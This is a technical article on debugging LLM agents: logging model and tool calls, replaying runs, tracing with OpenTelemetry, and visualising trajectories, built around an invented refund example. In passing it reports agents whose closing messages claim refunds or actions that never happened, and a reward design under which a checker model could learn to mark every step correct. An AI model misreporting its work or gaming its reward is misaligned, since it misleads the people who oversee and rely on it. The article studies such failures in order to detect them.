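# Debugging trained LLM agents: logging tool calls, visualising decisions and finding the causes of failures

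## What a trained agent does at each step, and what counts as explaining a failure

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools that can search a folder, query a database, run code, send a message or move money. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents taking over coding, code review and system validation from people, and lists business processes such as loan approval as candidates for the same change.

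Debugging an agent means finding out why it made a bad decision. When ordinary software fails, the cause is usually an instruction somebody wrote, and a programmer can rerun the same input, stop at the faulty line and read it. An agent can respond to the same request with different actions, and the rule behind each action comes from training, not from a line of code that a programmer can read.

### The loop and the policy

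At each step the model receives a text containing its instructions, the task and what has happened so far. It writes an output, often some reasoning followed by a tool call, a structured request to run a function, with a tool name and arguments. The program around the model, called the scaffold (also called a "harness"), carries out the request, adds the result to the text as an observation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or one of the scaffold's stopping rules applies. "Agent" here means the model and the scaffold together.

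A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A run's full sequence of steps is its trajectory, and the transcript is the readable record of that trajectory. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 trajectories for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The trajectories averaged 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work at a terminal, and the longest had 200.

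Write h for the history before step t: the task x, then the earlier actions and observations, so h = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). The agent's policy π(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a given that history. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so for an action made of tokens w₁ to wₙ

π(a | h) = p(w₁ | h) × p(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | h, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

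This policy also depends on the scaffold, which sets how much of h the model receives and how much randomness goes into picking each token.

Training sets the probabilities. Pretraining adjusts billions of numerical parameters so that the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Developers may then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the work they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely (one common method scores each attempt relative to others at the same task). No one writes a rule such as "use the newest version of a document" at any stage. A model picks up that habit, or the opposite one, because it went along with good predictions or high rewards during training.

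Rahman and colleagues describe how easily a reward can train a model to do the wrong thing. They trained a small model, Scout, to identify wrong steps in agents' transcripts. An obvious reward is the average of two rates: the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct and the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. But a model that marks every step as correct scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5 without catching any wrong steps. They multiplied the rates instead, which reduces that model's score to 0. With the average, Scout might well have learned to mark nearly every step as correct, and an engineer could not have discovered this by reading its code.

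### An invented example: the refund

For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop might handle a return of headphones that cost $240 and arrived 45 days ago. The shop's current policy refunds half the price for returns after 30 days, so the correct refund is $120.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | $240, delivered 45 days ago |
| 2 | Searches the help pages for the refund policy | Two versions, each with a date |
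| 3 | Opens the older version and adopts it as the rule for this case | "Full refund within 60 days" |
| 4–8 | Checks identity, payment method and the condition of the item | Ordinary replies |
| 9 | Calls the refund tool for $240 | Success |
| 10 | Sends a confirmation email | Sent |
| 11 | Thanks the customer and closes the conversation | None |

The shop's tools can't reverse a refund. Every call returned normally, and the customer has no reason to complain. In a test, a checker (the program that checks whether a finished run succeeded) would compare the final database with the correct one and find that $120 too much was refunded, but in live service there may be no checker.

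This is a silent failure, in which the run misses its goal without raising an error. Such failures are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from a simulated customer-service benchmark. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not taken place, such as a $686 refund that was not in the database. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample. A search for this pattern would miss the refund run, because the refund exists and only its amount is wrong.

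Ordinary software tests may miss an agent's silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers one personal-assistant system, run by Wu. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests, people looking at its output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures.

### Where the fault can lie

The overpayment could have started in five places, and each calls for a different repair.

In the plainest case the fault lies in the model: the search results showed both dates, and it opened the older page anyway. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, went through 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that work in a terminal, using seven models of 2025. They put 57.9% of the errors that settled the outcome down to information that the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread, and 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill. One agent learned that the `sudo` program was not installed, took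 this to mean that it lacked permission, and set up a shared directory in the wrong place. (A language model drafted these labels before two people reviewed each run, so the draft may have swayed them.)

But suppose the scaffold had shortened the search results and cut off the dates. The model would never have received the relevant fact, so retraining it would be the wrong fix. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model rejected one of the scaffold's settings, the scaffold suppressed the error, and every task was recorded as failed after exactly one model call. The log looked plausible, but searching it for poor reasoning would have been useless because the rejected setting had caused the failures.

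It is less clear how much the scaffold matters in general. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under four scaffolds and concluded that the pattern depends on the task and the environment's feedback. But their scaffolds ran on different tasks, so they are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues ran every model with every scaffold on the same 89 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% with one scaffold and 40% with another. GPT-5 went from 34% to 45%, but with one run per task, that gap might be due to chance. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns how agents fail and the second how often they fail.

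A tool can also return a wrong result with no error, for instance by serving the old page under the current title. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents such faults in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Some of these faults show up as arithmetic errors, since the number of records that meet a condition and the number that do not must add up to the total. Other failures involve both the model and the tool. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to switch off a user's automatic email reply. It chose the right account and the right tool, and the call returned without error. But the stored value was a piece of text, which the software treats as "true", so the reply stayed on. The cause could be described as the model sending text or the tool accepting it, and the tool is probably easier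 to fix.

The environment is everything the agent reaches through its tools: files, databases, web pages, networks and other people. In this example, the shop left two policies online. Annotators differ on when to blame an agent for problems in its environment. *CodeTracer* (2026) counts a setup step that fails for outside reasons against the agent only if the agent chose a path it could have avoided. Zhao and colleagues trace 9.4% of decisive errors to the environment, but 1,197 of their 5,040 planned runs had already dropped out, mainly because of infrastructure and scaffold problems, so the true share of such problems is higher.

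Finally, the task or the checker may be at fault. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* has separate categories for requests that lack necessary information and requests that no available tool can meet. A checker whose answer key still followed the old refund policy would pass the $240 refund and fail a correct one. Checkers also miss damage that their tests don't cover. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents just after a real error. In 40 of the 84 AppWorld runs that then passed the benchmark's tests, the error was still there, and in some cases it was a duplicate payment.

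### What a debugger has to find out

Someone debugging the refund run has four questions. What happened? Which step mattered? Why did the agent choose it? Will it do so again?

Records of a run can establish what happened, such as what the search returned at step 2, whether the dates reached the model, and what the refund tool did. A transcript includes these facts only to the extent that the scaffold saved them.

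Finding the step that caused a failure is hard, because the failure may become visible only long afterwards. In each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the point after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of failure. The median position of the decisive error was step 7, and the other two came around steps 12 and 16. In one run, a command to change directory failed without a message at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong directory, and no error appeared until step 23.

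A debugger also can't assume that the first mistake in the transcript caused the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs. Each run had one critical error, and the agents later repaired 61.9% of the other errors.

The decisive step is the step held to have caused the failure. Researchers identify it in at least three ways, one of which is annotation. Rahman and colleagues asked people to mark the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. In the refund run, that is step 3, provided the model could see the dates. If the scaffold had cut off the dates, step 3 would be a reasonable choice.

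The decisive step can also be defined by reachability, as the first step after which the agent can no longer succeed. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) sets νₜ = 1 if, after the first t actions, some sequence of actions within the remaining step limit still leads to success, and νₜ = 0 otherwise. The decisive step is t* = min{t ≥ 1 : νₜ = 0}. For the refund, this is step 9, because until then the agent could still have opened the current policy and paid $120.

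The third definition is based on the effect of a correction. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would turn failure into success, and attributes the failure to the earliest such step. Correcting either step 3 or step 9 would probably be enough, so the failure is attributed to step 3. Correcting step 3 might not be enough, though, because the agent could still reopen the old page at step 5. Replay (restoring the run at some step and letting the agent continue) can therefore only estimate the chance of success from that step, called its prefix value.

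In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, and no single step was the turning point.

Reachability also separates omissions from harmful actions. In an omission, the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. *ClawForge* (2026) describes agents that retire an outdated task and stop before creating its replacement. If the refund agent had said goodbye at step 8, the customer would not have had the money yet, but another call could have fixed that. A harmful action makes the goal unreachable, as step 9 does. Dokme and colleagues checked whether 129 real errors could be corrected. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that none was possible for 15, and could not tell for the other 57. Where they could establish exactly when correction became impossible, it was at the erroneous action itself, so a warning one step later would have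 been too late.

The agent's choice at step 3 can be explained at two levels. Something in the history may have led to it, perhaps that the older page came first in the list, and something in training made the model sensitive to that. The reasoning text at step 3 is a clue to both, but the same policy produced it, so it needs checking like any other output.

How likely the agent is to repeat the mistake depends on π, and one transcript provides little evidence about that. As Huo and colleagues point out, a single failure may reflect a real defect, an unlucky sample, a condition in the environment or some mixture. Suppose the agent opens the older page in 3% of cases with this history. Twenty reruns from step 3 would then all go right with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, and someone debugging the agent could easily conclude that the problem had gone away. Over 10,000 similar requests, the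 same error rate would produce about 300 overpayments, or $36,000. That estimate assumes that other customers' histories share whatever features of this one led the agent to open the older page.

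## Recording model calls and tool calls so that a run can be reconstructed

An engineer investigating the $240 refund needs to know whether the model's input at step 3 included the dates of the two policies, because that determines whether to fix the model or the scaffold. Only a saved copy of the exact input can show this, and many logs omit it because it is long and contains many customer details.

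### What to save at each step

A log is sufficient for debugging if an engineer can use it to reconstruct what the model received and wrote at each step, and what the scaffold and tools then did.

| What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The model's exact input: instructions, task and history, after any shortening by the scaffold | What could the model have known when it chose? |
| Tool definitions: the names, descriptions and argument formats in the input | Which actions were open to it? |
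| Model version requested and returned, and the sampling settings sent | Which policy produced the action? |
| Raw output, and the reason it ended | Did the model write this action, or did the scaffold misread it? |
| Tool arguments and the complete result | What did the agent ask for, and what came back? |
| Errors and retries, with each attempt kept separate | Did something fail that the scaffold hid or repaired? |
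| Start and end times | In what order did things happen, and was the information still fresh? |
| State changes: the affected data before and after the call | What did the call really do? |
| Versions of the scaffold and the environment | Would the same request meet the same program and data today? |

The settings in a log can differ from the ones the scaffold sent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic financial tasks. For the Anthropic models, the logs listed a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token), but the requests had never included a temperature, so those models ran at the vendor's default. Recording the raw output matters for a similar reason. When Khatchadourian's program found no valid decision in a model's output, it filled in the last label on the list of allowed decisions, and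 the logs did not distinguish these labels from decisions a model had made.

Each retry needs its own log entry because a refund call that times out may still have gone through. A log that keeps only the successful second attempt would then miss one of the customer's two payments. State changes also need entries because a tool's reply can be misleading. In *OfficePrism*, for example, an automatic email reply stayed on after a call returned without error.

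A sparse log of steps 3 and 9 might consist of two lines:

```
14:02:11   step 3   open_page   OK
14:02:58   step 9   refund      OK
```

These lines fit almost any explanation of the overpayment. A sufficient log of the same steps could look like this:

```
STEP 3, attempt 1
scaffold       returns-agent 2.8.1; help pages as of 1 September
model          requested "shop-model"; returned "shop-model-2026-08-14"
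sampling       temperature 0.2 sent; no seed sent
tools offered  search_help, open_page, refund, ... (full text: file d41c)
model input    6,212 tokens (full text: file 9be2), ending with
                 1. Returns policy, 1 March 2024, page 112
                 2. Returns policy, 1 May 2026, page 340
raw output     "The returns policy is the first result."
               open_page {"page": 112}
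tool result    "Full refund within 60 days ..." (full text: file 07aa)
error          none
time           model 14:02:08.9 to 14:02:11.1; tool 0.2 s
state change   none

STEP 9, attempt 1
(scaffold, model, sampling and tools as at step 3)
model input    9,840 tokens (full text: file 5c10)
raw output     "The item qualifies for a full refund."
               refund {"order": "A-5521", "amount": 240.00}
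tool result    {"status": "success", "refund": "R-901"}
error          none
time           model 14:02:55.0 to 14:02:57.4; tool 0.6 s
state change   refunds: row R-901 added, 240.00
               order A-5521: "delivered" changed to "refunded"
```

Both dates are in the input at step 3, so the scaffold did not cut them off. The older page came first in the list, and the raw output refers to "the first result", so the order of the results is a plausible cause that an engineer could test.

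### How much the missing fields matter

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such fields help in finding a fault. They ran three agent systems on public benchmarks of research questions, web tasks and software repair, and kept the 220 of 380 runs that failed. Two of the systems are teams of models with different roles, and the third is a single software agent.

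A proxy between each scaffold and the model vendor collects the records. It stores every request and response and passes them on, so it captures exactly what went to the model without changes to the agent's code. It can save a tool's result only if that result passes through it. A change in a shop's database, for example, would not pass through the proxy, so the tool or the database would have to log it.

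Three annotators read the complete records. For each failure, they marked the responsible component and the decisive step, which they defined by reachability. If a later component was supposed to catch an error but didn't, they marked the missed check. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

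Chen and colleagues then gave the records to a judge, a language model (GPT-4o by default) that assesses a run. The judge could look through the steps one at a time and had the correct answer to the task. The researchers repeated the test on the same runs with some fields removed. "Metadata" here covers the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the design of the system.

| Record given to the judge | Correct component | Correct step |
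|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without model inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a relative gain of 76% in step accuracy. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct answers across the 220 runs. The annotators worked from complete records, so a judge given only the outputs may sometimes have been marked wrong for an answer that was reasonable on its evidence. Such an answer is still of little use to a developer, who needs the real cause.

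Even with the complete record, the judge identified the correct step in only 30% of runs, and this fell to 26% when it was not given the correct answer to the task. In Magentic-One, one of the teams of models, accuracy was 8% for decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared, so a current judge would probably score higher overall. It is less clear whether the gap between complete and partial records would shrink, because no judge can use information, such as a date, that was not recorded. An earlier collection of 184 failures, *Who&When*, contains only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of the failures.

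### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

A flat list of log lines becomes hard to follow once an agent calls several tools at once or hands work to another agent. Engineers therefore often store a run as a trace, which is a tree of spans. Each span describes one operation. It has a name, start and end times, a status, a set of named values called attributes, and an identifier that links it to the operation that started it. Part of the refund run would look like this:

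```
invoke_agent returns-agent
├─ chat shop-model              step 3: model writes the call
├─ execute_tool open_page       step 3: scaffold carries it out
│    └─ read help page 112
├─ ...
├─ chat shop-model              step 9: model writes the call
└─ execute_tool refund          step 9: scaffold carries it out
     └─ add row to refunds
```

The lowest-level spans in a trace can come from ordinary software, such as a payment service, so an engineer can follow a model's decision to the database row it changed.

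The names in this tree follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its conventions for generative AI use `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for a conversational model call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation the call belongs to. A team that raises the version number each time it changes its scaffold can later tell which scaffold each run used.

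By default, such a trace is closer to the sparse log than to the sufficient one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires only the operation type and the provider. It calls for the requested model where available, and recommends the returned model, the temperature, the token counts and the reason the output ended. Input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, so an engineer has to switch them on. The document recommends against including tool definitions by default because they can be large. The attribute lists for model calls and agent calls don't cover database changes, so a team has to add its own attributes for them.

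Turning on message recording may not be enough, because the conventions allow recording software to shorten messages. If the recorder cuts the dates off the end of the search results, an engineer may wrongly blame the scaffold for losing them. A recorder should therefore mark every cut it makes itself.

The conventions are still unstable. In May 2026, their status was "Development", and version 1.41 had just added a rule that the name of an `execute_tool` span must include the tool's name, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June, with version 1.42.0, the project moved them from its core repository to a separate one (Rubinlake, *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*). Their status was still "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

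Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name misses runs that used the old one. The same company may use both names, since OpenTelemetry tells existing recording software to keep to version 1.36 or earlier until a user opts in to the newer format. It is worth saving the version of the conventions with every trace.

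### Why a rerun differs, even at temperature zero

Rerunning the refund task can't reliably replace a complete log, because the agent may well act differently the second time, even at temperature zero.

Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), the same prompt can produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A token's score depends on a very large number of such additions. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one ranks first. Every later token then follows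 a different text, and the agent may call a different tool.

In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 50 times on each of two tasks involving the Python libraries Astropy and SymPy, using greedy decoding. The standard deviation of the number of output tokens was 43% of the mean on the Astropy task and 103% on the SymPy task. In 31 of the 50 SymPy runs, the agent got stuck in a loop of repeated tool calls and text. The tools also ran afresh each time, so they may have caused some of the variation. A fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator) offers limited help with a remote model. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

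The shop's data and the model may also have changed since the original run. If the shop has deleted the older policy, a rerun will pay $120 and the engineer will learn nothing about the original choice. The vendor may also have assigned the name "shop-model" to a newer version.

Whether two runs count as the same depends on which parts of them are compared. In Khatchadourian's data, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 cases of faulty financial data three times each. All three runs reached the same final decision in 84% of the cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and called the tools in the same order in 26%. These runs used the vendor's default temperature, so sampling may account for part of the variation. On a trade with a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates a case to a human.

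If a log records only tool names, a run that opened page 340 looks the same as one that opened page 112, because both show `open_page` at step 3. Khatchadourian's logs did not consistently preserve arguments and results, so his comparisons cover only the tool names and their order. In three compliance cases, another model, GPT-OSS 20B, always called the same tools in the same order but did not always reach the same decision.

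Agreement also falls as the number of runs grows. If an agent makes one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so their agreement rates are not directly comparable.

### Replaying a run from its record

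A replay program avoids the model's variability by returning the responses it stored during the original run. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes one such system, ActiveGraph. It writes everything that happens in a run to a log that only grows, and each event points to the event that caused it. Replay depends on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. For practical purposes, any change to the data gives a different code.

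1. During the original run, ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash of the request, which covers the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
2. During replay, the scaffold's own code runs again and builds its requests as before.
3. ActiveGraph hashes each new request and looks for a match. If it finds one, it returns the stored response without calling the model or the tool.

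In strict replay, ActiveGraph compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops with an error at the first difference, which lets an engineer confirm that the log is complete. Permissive replay also uses stored responses where it can, but when a request has no match, perhaps because someone edited a prompt, it makes a fresh call and records the result as part of a new run. An engineer can therefore use it to change something and see what follows.

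Passing a strict replay shows that the scaffold's code produces the same events when given the same responses. As Nakajima makes clear, it is not evidence that the model would make the same choice again. ActiveGraph's demonstration produces identical logs each time, with 671 events and 103 model calls, because it reads every response from a file.

Hash matching is also fragile. If the scaffold writes the current time into the prompt, no replayed request will match its recorded hash. Nakajima therefore requires the code to take times and random identifiers from the log or from the system's own repeatable generator. The program doesn't check this in advance, but strict replay identifies the first event that differs. Some other differences are only in format, such as the order of the fields in a tool's arguments, and a recorder can put the fields into a standard order before hashing. Khatchadourian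 warns against discarding fields to get a better match, since a changed account number is usually a real difference.

Identical tool calls can return different results. An agent may check an order's status before and after a refund, using the same tool and arguments, and get "delivered" the first time and "refunded" the second. A key made only from the tool name and arguments cannot distinguish these calls, so the recorder also needs to save each call's position in the run.

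Suppose an engineer adds "use the newest policy" to the prompt and replays the refund run from step 3. The agent now opens page 340, which it never opened in the original run, so there is no stored result to return. The replay program can stop there, or it can get a result in one of three ways. It can call the live tool, but the help page may have changed since the original run. It can run the tool on a restored copy of the environment, which takes work to build. Or it can make up a plausible reply, which may steer the agent somewhere that the real reply would not.

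At step 9, the new call asks for a refund of $120 instead of $240, so its hash matches no recorded call. A program that responds by calling the shop's live payment system would send the customer another $120. For tools that change anything outside the run, the safe default is to block unmatched calls or send them to a copy of the system.

Under Khatchadourian's protocol, the engineer specifies the case, the model and where it runs, the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser (the code that extracts decisions from the output), the stopping rule and the state of the environment before a replay begins. The specification also distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools' responses or the whole environment stay frozen. A controlled replay needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls, and the engineer should reset the environment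 between attempts if the tools can modify it.

Pan and colleagues use a different kind of replay, in which the model runs as normal but the program replaces each token it generates with the recorded one. The tools do not run, and the program just waits as long as they originally took. Pan and colleagues built this to compare the speed of servers, but with an open-weight model the same method should also let researchers recompute the model's internal activations for a recorded run. For this, the log should hold the tokens themselves, because converting text back into tokens may give a different sequence.

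### What complete records cost

If a recorder saves the full input of every model call, storage grows faster than the length of the run, because the scaffold sends the history again with each call. For a starting prompt of p tokens and n steps that each add s tokens, the saved inputs total np + sn(n − 1)/2 tokens. The longest run that Rahman and colleagues collected had 200 steps. With p = 5,000 and s = 1,000, a run of that length takes 20.9 million tokens to store, although it contains only about 205,000 tokens of distinct text. The recorder can instead save each piece of text once, under its hash, and keep an ordered list of the pieces in each call's input. The engineer can then rebuild the exact input, including any shortening by the scaffold, from roughly a hundredth of the storage.

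Many companies also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A common rule keeps every trace that contains an error and a small share of the rest. The refund run contains no error, so this rule would probably discard it. A better rule would keep every run in which the agent did something irreversible, such as paying out money.

Personal data is harder to handle. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain it, and a refund run includes at least the customer's name, address and payment details. Chen and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by running public benchmark tasks in a browser without anyone's personal profile. They still filtered out file paths and possible identifiers automatically, then inspected every record by hand before release. A shop with thousands of conversations a day could not inspect them all by hand.

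Removing personal data from a log can also remove the evidence needed to explain a failure. If an agent sent a parcel to the wrong address, a log with all addresses blacked out won't show why. Replacing each address with a hash lets an engineer see that two addresses differ, but not that the agent swapped the street number. Hashes of short values such as phone numbers also give weak protection, since anyone can hash every possible number and compare. Consistent labels such as "address A" and "address B" keep more of the meaning. But any replacement changes the model's input, so the edited log can't be used for an exact replay. One workable arrangement is to keep the encrypted originals for a short time, let only a few people access them, and use an edited copy for everyday searching. Legal duties to keep logs, which a later section covers, may limit how short that time can be.

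Passwords and access keys should never reach the log. The scaffold can let the model refer to a key by name ("payments-key") and insert the real value only when it sends the call, after the recorder has saved the arguments. Tool results need filtering too, because an agent that prints a configuration file may copy a password into its history, and from there into every later model input.

Some vendors return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the "raw output" in the log is missing text that the model wrote before it acted. The recorder should label the summary as a summary and save the number of reasoning tokens, which Greptime lists among the additions in version 1.41 of the conventions. An engineer who sees a two-sentence summary of 3,000 reasoning tokens can then judge how much is missing. If the vendor also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the scaffold to send back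 with the next request, the recorder should save that too, because it is part of the next step's input.

Leaving the model's reasoning out of a log is probably less of a problem than leaving out its input. Chen and colleagues argue that the most important thing for a log to contain is the context in which each model call took place, not the model's intermediate reasoning. In the refund run, whether or not the full reasoning at step 3 mentioned the dates, the engineer would still need the search results to know whether the model had received them.

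## Visualising runs and policies

A complete record is often too long to read in full. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) uses 3,973 recorded runs of software-repair agents, which average 35,664 lines each. A visualisation makes such a run readable by leaving out nearly all of it, so an engineer needs to know what each kind of visualisation keeps.

### Order and repetition

The simplest picture of a run is a timeline, which *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) builds from a coding agent's log. Each rectangle represents one model response and the tool calls it triggered, in order from left to right. Four more rows repeat the sequence, one each for finding files, reading them, writing to them and executing code. Each row colours the rectangles in its category and leaves the others grey. The program assigns these categories by simple rules, so the command `find` counts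 as finding and `cat` as reading. A graph underneath shows the tokens the model wrote separately from those the tools returned.

A timeline like this can show whether an agent tested its work. Kawamoto and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same bug in Immich, a photo manager. In one run, the agent repeatedly edited the code and then ran tests. In another, it attempted a similar repair but ran no tests after its edits. On a different bug, two runs both used many tokens. In one, the model kept reconsidering how to make the repair, and in the other it read very large files. These two problems need different fixes, but an engineer could not tell which had occurred by looking at the finished code.

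All the rectangles have the same width, so Agent ATO shows the order of the steps but not how long they took. When an engineer suspects a slow tool, a timeline in clock time is more useful, and *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) provides one.

Timelines get long when an agent repeats itself, so Graphectory Viewer merges identical actions into one node and draws arrows between nodes in the order of execution. A repeated sequence of actions then appears as a loop. Colours show the phase: locating the bug, patching it, validating the patch, or general activity. The phase depends on context, so running the tests counts as locating the bug before an edit and as validating the patch afterwards. On average, a run is reduced to about 35 nodes and 50 arrows, and clicking on a node shows the original text.

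Merging makes the order harder to follow. In one of Jyu and colleagues' examples, a single node covers steps 0, 1 and 4 and has two colours, because the same command served two purposes. For a whole collection of runs, the tool draws a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how many runs moved from one phase to the next. An engineer can use it to see whether failed runs tend to skip validation. (The state machines in a later section also combine many runs, but they are fitted models of behaviour.)

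### Alternatives and the links between thoughts and actions

A decision can look reasonable to a reader who doesn't know which options the agent passed over. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a long research run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn by the agent, and the branches show which paths it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with reasons. A tree of the refund run could show "use the May 2026 policy" as an abandoned branch at step 3, but only if the agent had written down that it considered the newer policy.

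*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how one step leads to the next. It splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, and a person labels the links between them using a set of twelve labels. If a test fails and the agent's next thought draws the wrong conclusion from it, the person labels the link "misinterpretation". If the next thought ignores the result, the label is "no influence". An engineer can then filter the graph to see only the links where something went wrong.

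The labelling takes a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two researchers labelled about 14,000 pairs in 120 runs, and the initial annotation took months. TraceView also only links parts of the same step or of neighbouring steps. It could link the search results at step 2 to the choice of page at step 3, but it can't link the old policy at step 3 to the payment at step 9.

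### Which output fed which later call

The refund run looks like this as a timeline, with rows suited to a shop:

```
Step       1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  11
Search     ■   ■
Read               ■
Check                  ■   ■   ■   ■   ■
Act                                        ■   ■
Reply                                              ■
```

The agent looks careful in this picture because it searches, reads the policy and makes five checks before paying. But nothing in the picture connects step 3 to step 9, and a correct run that opened the newer page and refunded $120 would look exactly the same.

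A dataflow graph instead links each tool's output to the later calls that used it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, build such graphs from ordinary logs. Their program collects identifying strings from each output, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers. Write K(eⱼ) for the strings that identify an output e of call j, and R(i) for the strings that the arguments of call i refer to. The program draws an arrow from eⱼ to call i if

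K(eⱼ) ∩ R(i) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

that is, if a later call refers to something that the earlier one returned. The refund run then looks like this, with solid lines for exact matches and a dashed line for an inferred link:

```
step 1: look up order ──> order A-5521, $240 ───────> step 9: refund $240

^
step 2: search ─┬─> page 112 ──> step 3: open page        :
                │                └─> "Full refund" - - - -┘
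                └─> page 340 (no later call uses it)
```

An engineer can now trace the overpayment from the refund back to the outdated page, and then to the search. The graph also shows that the agent found page 340, the current policy, but never opened it. The checks at steps 4 to 8 do not appear in this part of the graph because they supplied neither the amount nor the rule.

But the most important arrow is the dashed one, and exact matching would not find it. The refund call contains only an order number and an amount, and both could have come from step 1. The evidence for the dashed arrow is the sentence the model wrote before the call, "The item qualifies for a full refund", which echoes the wording of page 112. To find links like this, AgentTrails has a further stage that collects weaker matches, such as shared terms, and uses a language model to propose changes to the graph. The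 program rejects any change that would make a later step feed an earlier one, and it keeps exact, weaker and model-proposed links distinguishable.

A shop could make this link easier to find by adding a required argument to the refund tool for the page number of the policy the model is applying. Exact matching would then connect page 112 to the payment, and the tool could reject outdated pages. But the model would still write the argument itself, so it could name a page that did not affect its decision.

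It is unclear how accurate these graphs are in general. Wu and colleagues have marked by hand the 234 correct links in ten runs and call the early results promising, but they have not finished the evaluation.

### What the user studies measured

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of models that work by sending each other messages. It shows a run as a column of blocks, one per message. A user can edit an earlier message and continue the run from there, and the new version appears as another column beside the old one. Like several of the tools above, AGDebugger comes with a small user study, which tested whether people could explain a failure.

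| Tool | People and task | Measured result | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 people answered questions about what happened in a run | 90 seconds per question instead of 145; 93% correct instead of 80% | Less effort and frustration |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 people searched for runs with given features | 21 of 25 answers correct, instead of 2 of 25 | Ratings of 8 to 9 out of 10 |
| AGDebugger, error finding | 6 people described the errors in failed runs | Equally good descriptions with and without the full tool | 5 of 6 preferred the full tool |
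| AGDebugger, steering | 8 people tried to steer a failing run to the right answer | 2 succeeded; no comparison group | Going back to an earlier message rated 4.9 out of 5 |
| Atlas | 14 researchers reviewed runs on their own research questions | None | Clarity of the agent's decisions rated 6.0 out of 7, instead of 3.8 (medians) |
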